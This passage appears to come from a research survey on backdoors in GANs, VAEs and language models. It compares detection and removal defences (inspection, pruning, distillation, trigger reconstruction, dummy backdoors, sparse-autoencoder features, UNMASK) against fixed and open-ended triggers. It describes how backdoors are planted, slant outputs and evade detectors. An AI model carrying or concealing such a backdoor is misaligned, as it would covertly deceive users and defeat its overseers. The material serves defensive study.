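Normally distributed noise always meets the condition on P_trigger, because its support is the whole latent space. The required gap between targets and normal data is more restrictive. A devil's face among digits satisfies it, but biased records and slanted summaries do not, because a clean model could also produce them. The continuity condition excludes the separate path, which switches between two generators without leaking.

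### How small the leak can be

Suppose the latent space has 100 dimensions and a generator gives abnormal outputs within a distance of 1 from its trigger. A random draw is most likely to hit the trigger if it is at the origin, where the normal distribution is densest. The squared distance of a draw from the origin follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, so the probability that a draw falls within a distance of 1 is about 1.8 × 10^−80.

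In the infinite-family experiments, the triggers are all vectors whose first 50 components are zero. Only those 50 components affect the distance to the nearest trigger, so the chi-squared distribution has 50 degrees of freedom and the probability rises to about 1.2 × 10^−33. A random sample is almost 10^47 times more likely to hit this family than the single trigger, but a defender drawing a billion samples per second would still need more than 10^16 years, on average, to hit it once.

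A million samples would have a good chance of finding a leak only if abnormal outputs extended about 4 units from the 50-dimensional subspace, or about 7 units from a single trigger at the origin. Typical samples are only about 7 units from the subspace and 10 units from the single trigger, so such a leak would cover a large part of the path to an ordinary input. Rawat and colleagues saw abrupt changes around single triggers, which suggests that real leaks are much narrower.

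### Inspecting a generator

Proposed defences inspect either the model or its outputs. In a static inspection of the model, the defender examines the network's structure and weights for oddities such as parallel paths, blocks of zeros or more capacity than the task needs. In a dynamic inspection, the defender runs the network and looks for units that stay inactive on ordinary noise, or for outputs that change too much when the defender slightly alters the noise or the weights. The simplest way to inspect outputs is to draw many samples and examine the strangest ones. The defender can also use optimisation to search the latent space for noise vectors that give a suspicious output.

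To test the output inspections, Rawat and colleagues drew a million samples from each generator and recorded the smallest squared distance to the devil's face. They then ran an optimiser from five random starting points to search for the closest image. A distance near zero means the search found the hidden face.

| Attack | MNIST: closest of a million samples | MNIST: optimisation | CIFAR-10: closest of a million samples | CIFAR-10: optimisation |
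|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean GAN | 1,820.4 | 820.64 | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| Second discriminator | 1,824.3 | 0.0814 | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.0983 | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.0021 | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.51 | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

Random sampling never found the target. Three of the values are well below those for the clean GANs, but even the corresponding images were farther from the devil's face than the closest match an optimiser could produce with a clean GAN.

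Optimisation exposed every attack on the GANs except ReX. On the VAE, it came within 0.38 of the target for all three attacks, including ReX. Rawat and colleagues found a better way to search for ReX in the GANs, but it required detailed knowledge of how the attacker had altered the network.

Both tests measured distance to the devil's face, so they require the defender to know the target. A defender who doesn't know it could look for samples far from the training data or from the usual clusters of outputs. The paper recommends this but does not measure how well it works.

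Static inspection exposed both the separate path and ReX, which it detected on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST from the blocks of zeros in the enlarged layers. The Fashion-MNIST result seems to come from the clothing experiment, which would make it the only one of these inspection results for an open-ended family of targets. This result is unsurprising because the zeros come from how ReX enlarges a network and would be there with one trigger or infinitely many. The weights of the backdoored StyleGAN looked normal, and Rawat and colleagues concluded that optimisation seemed to be the only way to find the backdoor. They report no detection results for dynamic inspection.

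All the distances in the table come from attacks with one trigger and one target image. An infinite family of triggers should make the optimiser's search easier, since reaching any one of them is enough. An open-ended family of targets need not make it harder if the defender knows what kind of target to look for. For example, a defender who suspects that the targets are clothing can search for one shirt without listing every garment. But a defender who suspects nothing in particular has no target to give the optimiser. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on the infinite-family generators.

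### Pruning and distillation

A defender can try to remove any backdoor a model might have without first looking for one. Rawat and colleagues tried two methods on the MNIST GANs with single triggers.

Pruning switches off the parts of a network that contribute little to its ordinary work, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. In one test, researchers ran 10,000 ordinary noise vectors through each generator, ranked the outputs of an early layer by average activity, and switched off the least active ones. With half of the outputs off, ordinary digits changed little, and the trigger no longer produced a proper devil's face in the TrAIL, ReD and ReX models. The ReX model produced a digit instead, while the other two produced a distorted picture. Pruning had almost no effect on the backdoor made with a second discriminator.

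In distillation, a new generator learns to copy the suspect generator on ordinary noise. It is never trained on a trigger, so it should not learn what the triggers do. After distillation, the squared distance from the output on the trigger to the devil's face was 2,304 for ReD and 2,314 for ReX, farther than the closest of a million clean digits. For TrAIL and the second discriminator, the distances were 980 and 1,418, closer than any of the million clean digits, so some trace of the target seems to have survived.

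Distillation also altered the ordinary digits, with an expected distortion between 12.2 and 24.1, which means a typical pixel changed by 6% to 9% of the brightness range. Planting the backdoor with ReD had caused an expected distortion of only 0.11, so in this case distillation damaged the digits more than the attack had. Distilling a large model also takes a lot of compute, and a victim with that much compute might not have needed to download a generator in the first place.

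The argument for distillation holds for any number of triggers, but only if ordinary inputs almost never contain one. That is true when the triggers are vectors with 50 zero components, but not when a summariser's trigger is a politician's name. Anyone who copies that summariser using ordinary news articles will copy its slant too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw this happen when a new summariser was trained partly on a spun model's summaries.

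The effect of pruning is harder to predict. A network that has learned to generate a whole family of garments may use many of the same units for garments and digits, in which case pruning idle units would not help much.

### Every defence assumes something about the attack

Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and distillation assumes that ordinary inputs contain no triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence must make an assumption of this kind.

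Their argument concerns image classifiers with poisoned training data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. Yet every altered picture was correctly labelled, and a collection that nobody had tampered with could also contain cats in hats.

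Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Nobody planted this behaviour, but it fits most definitions of a backdoor. They conclude that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can tell planted features from natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack.

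The conclusion is strongest for targets that resemble normal outputs, such as summaries that favour one politician, because the summariser's purpose gives its buyer no rule for recognising them as wrong. The buyer of a digit generator, by contrast, knows that it should never draw a devil's face and can recognise that output as wrong on sight.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and open-ended families affect each assumption differently.

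Many defences assume that triggers are small or have a certain shape, which is the assumption that open-ended families most clearly break. SemBD, for example, responds to a scene described in any wording, so a defender has no fixed pattern to measure.

Other defences assume that triggered and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representations. This assumption could hold for a large family of triggers if the network represents them all similarly, as it might for angry sentences. It could also fail for a single trigger, so the size of the family does not determine whether the assumption holds.

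Another group of defenses relies on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the model with its normal task. This is reasonable when a poisoned example has a false label, but doubtful for meta-backdoors, whose outputs are meant to be good summaries or translations despite their slant. Training on such examples could teach the model something useful.

Some defences mathematically guarantee that an attacker who alters fewer than a given number of training examples will fail. The guarantee covers every possible trigger, so open-ended families do not weaken it. These defences assume that a model can perform well using only features that appear in many examples. But Khaddaj and colleagues note that accurate models often need rare features, which limits the guarantee to small numbers of poisoned examples. The guarantee also offers no protection when the attacker controls the training procedure,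 as in most of the attacks on GANs.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any function φ that assigns 0 or 1 to each input. g_φ(k) is the model's average output score on examples with the feature when k training examples have it. The feature's strength is g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k), the effect of one more training example with the feature. To illustrate this, they added a red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their defence removes the examples that have the strongest feature.

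This definition works for infinite families because the function φ can be "the writer sounds angry" as well as "the picture has a red square". An attacker whose trigger is weaker than some natural feature would have done better to use that feature instead. However, a slight slant can be valuable to an attacker without being the strongest feature in the data. The method also needs the training set, which most people who download a model do not have.

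### Reconstructing the trigger

Defenders who have only the finished model can examine its weights or try to work out its trigger. The US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe compared the two over several years. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the test models grew larger.

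Neither strategy transferred easily from images to language. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", partly because triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models because there are too many possible inputs to search. Trigger inversion has the best record in their programme, but it was designed to find a fixed trigger, and open-ended families don't have one.

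*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that narrows the search for triggers by extracting text the model has memorised. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner looks for likely triggers in the extracted text, then checks whether they cause the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that the researchers had observed in backdoored models.

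According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

In a separate test, the backdoor made the model write insecure code, a target that countless different programs would meet. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. This is evidence that trigger reconstruction can work even when the target is open-ended, because the scanner does not have to know the target in advance.

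Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, describes a backdoor as a rule that responds to a "trigger phrase". AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the method focuses on fixed triggers and that the researchers expect context-dependent triggers to be harder to reconstruct.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central idea on a trigger defined by meaning. The backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and another language model checked them for signs of the trigger. Only one was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it showed interest rather than obsession.

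The paper then ranked the same texts with its own method. The Harry Potter question came second, between a string of digits and an arithmetic statement that were both essentially noise. An investigator reading the top results might notice the subject but would still have to guess what about it mattered. The test covered only one backdoor and used unprompted sampling, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that a defender can extract less from a trigger spread over many wordings than from a phrase repeated word for word in the training data.

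Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to learn what triggers it. Their tools search for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the same behavior without the trigger, then interpret that change by comparing it with features that are easier to understand. The tools recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

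A defender could also train the model to describe its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model as it works backwards from its bad outputs to their cause. In principle, a model could describe a whole family of triggers in one sentence ("the user is angry"), so the defender would not have to list them. But the method targets implanted triggers that a model can state precisely, and it is unclear how well it would handle a family with vague boundaries.

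*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored language models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a backdoor easier to detect, since a defender may not need the exact trigger, but harder to remove, since the other words would still work if a filter blocked the original.

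### Mechanisms that backdoors share

Some defences from 2026 examine what happens inside the model after a trigger appears, rather than the trigger itself. Triggers as different as a rare word and a Shakespearean sentence may work through the same internal change if both make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tested whether different triggers work in a similar way by comparing a model's activations on the same prompt with and without a trigger. The average difference is a vector, and two triggers that work in the same way should have vectors pointing in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for some pairs of different types. Part of this similarity may be because the triggers produce similar answers.

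The defence plants a second backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then trains the model to answer safely when that trigger appears. If both backdoors rely on the same mechanism, this training should disable the unknown one too.

The experiments included two open-ended families of triggers: any request in Shakespeare's style and any request with a certain grammatical structure. The target was also open-ended, because any answer that did not refuse a harmful request counted as a success. The defender's own trigger was a single made-up word. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B when the defender receives a finished model. BEEAR is an earlier defence.

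| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary safety training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Grammatical structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

These are the most encouraging results for open-ended families of triggers. Ordinary safety training barely weakened the style backdoor, so the dummy backdoor must have done more than reinforce refusals. The dummy backdoor also worked on Qwen and Mistral, where no more than 3.0% of attacks succeeded afterwards. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen but fell for Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale.

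The method mainly requires the defender to know what kind of target the attacker chose. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A defender can guess that an attacker might want to disable refusals, but it is much harder to guess that an attacker wants flattering summaries about one company. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* did not test slanted outputs of this kind, and its only test involving sentiment used one fixed insult as the target.

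In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism shared by backdoors with different targets. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of three backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found the ten features whose activity on triggered prompts differed most from the clean model's. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

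They then suppressed these features one at a time in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature eliminated a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and also reduced harmful advice triggered by a country's name by 81 percentage points. Suppressing another reduced false sentiment labels by 96 points. But when an attacker had planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, suppressing any single feature reduced its success by at most 42 points.

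Detection worked less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on one backdoor and used it to recognise triggered prompts for others. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifier scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models. This is better than guessing, but the classifier would still produce many false alarms in a system where triggered prompts are rare.

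They got their best results by preventing backdoors from forming. When they blocked the five shared features during training on poisoned data, the success rate in the Qwen model fell from 95% to 3% for harmful answers and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. In a small Gemma model, the success rate for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. Only whoever trains the model can use this defence, so it does not help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

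The harmful answers in these experiments form an open-ended family of targets. The triggers were short phrases or stated conditions, such as a country name, so the study does not show whether a style or mood activates the same features.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the switch. Other features, later in the model's computation, did control it. If backdoors share only these later features, a defence that targets them could work for many kinds of trigger, while one that targets trigger detection would need a new version for each family of triggers. This is a conjecture for open-ended triggers, because the study used only fixed ones.

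### Finding the suspicious word

A defender can also wait until a trigger arrives and block it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* does this with a detector called UNMASK, which multiplies two numbers to give each token (roughly a word) in a prompt a suspicion score.

One is the word's influence, measured by how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when the detector hides the word. The other is its independence from the rest of the prompt:

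independence = m / (m + c).

Here c is the probability the model assigns to the hidden word when the other words are visible, and m is the probability when they are all hidden too. A word that fits its context has a large c and a low independence score. A trigger inserted into an unrelated sentence should score high on both measures.

The researchers tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, including 32 made with ShadowMask. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered ones, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven defences adapted from other kinds of model. It also identified the trigger word more than 99% of the time. The defender can then insert that word into clean prompts and train the model to answer as if it were absent. This lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. When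 the researchers trained one backdoor to evade the detector, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

Some of the backdoors had open-ended targets because they disabled the model's refusals, and removal reduced their success from 87–89% to 4–5%. The triggers, however, were particular words or short sequences of words. Both parts of the suspicion score rely on the trigger being a word that stands apart from its sentence. If the trigger is anger, many words in a message express it together and fit with one another, so hiding one would probably change little. The high detection rate therefore cannot be assumed to hold for trigger families defined by meaning, and the removal method cannot be applied to them because it needs a word to insert.

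### How complete is removal?

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. The methods in their programme could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean, and the repair could harm its normal performance. The later attack success rates of 1% or 2% are much lower than those under older defences, but they do not remove this uncertainty.

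Small tests make it hard to tell whether a backdoor is gone. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used 99 harmful prompts for each measurement, so a rate of 1.0% means that one prompt still worked, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. A defender can reduce this uncertainty for a fixed trigger by testing it on more prompts. With an open-ended family, the defender must also sample the triggers, and the sample may miss a part of the family that the repair did not fix. The seven Shakespearean prompts that still worked on Llama could be random failures or could belong to such a part, and the average doesn't show which.

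Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine several safeguards, including checks on the origin of data and models, input filters at runtime, and continuous monitoring of the model's behaviour. Monitoring is useful when nobody can list the triggers because it can respond to a harmful output whose cause is unknown. It still depends on recognising the output as harmful, which is difficult when the output is a slightly flattering summary rather than something obvious like a devil's face.
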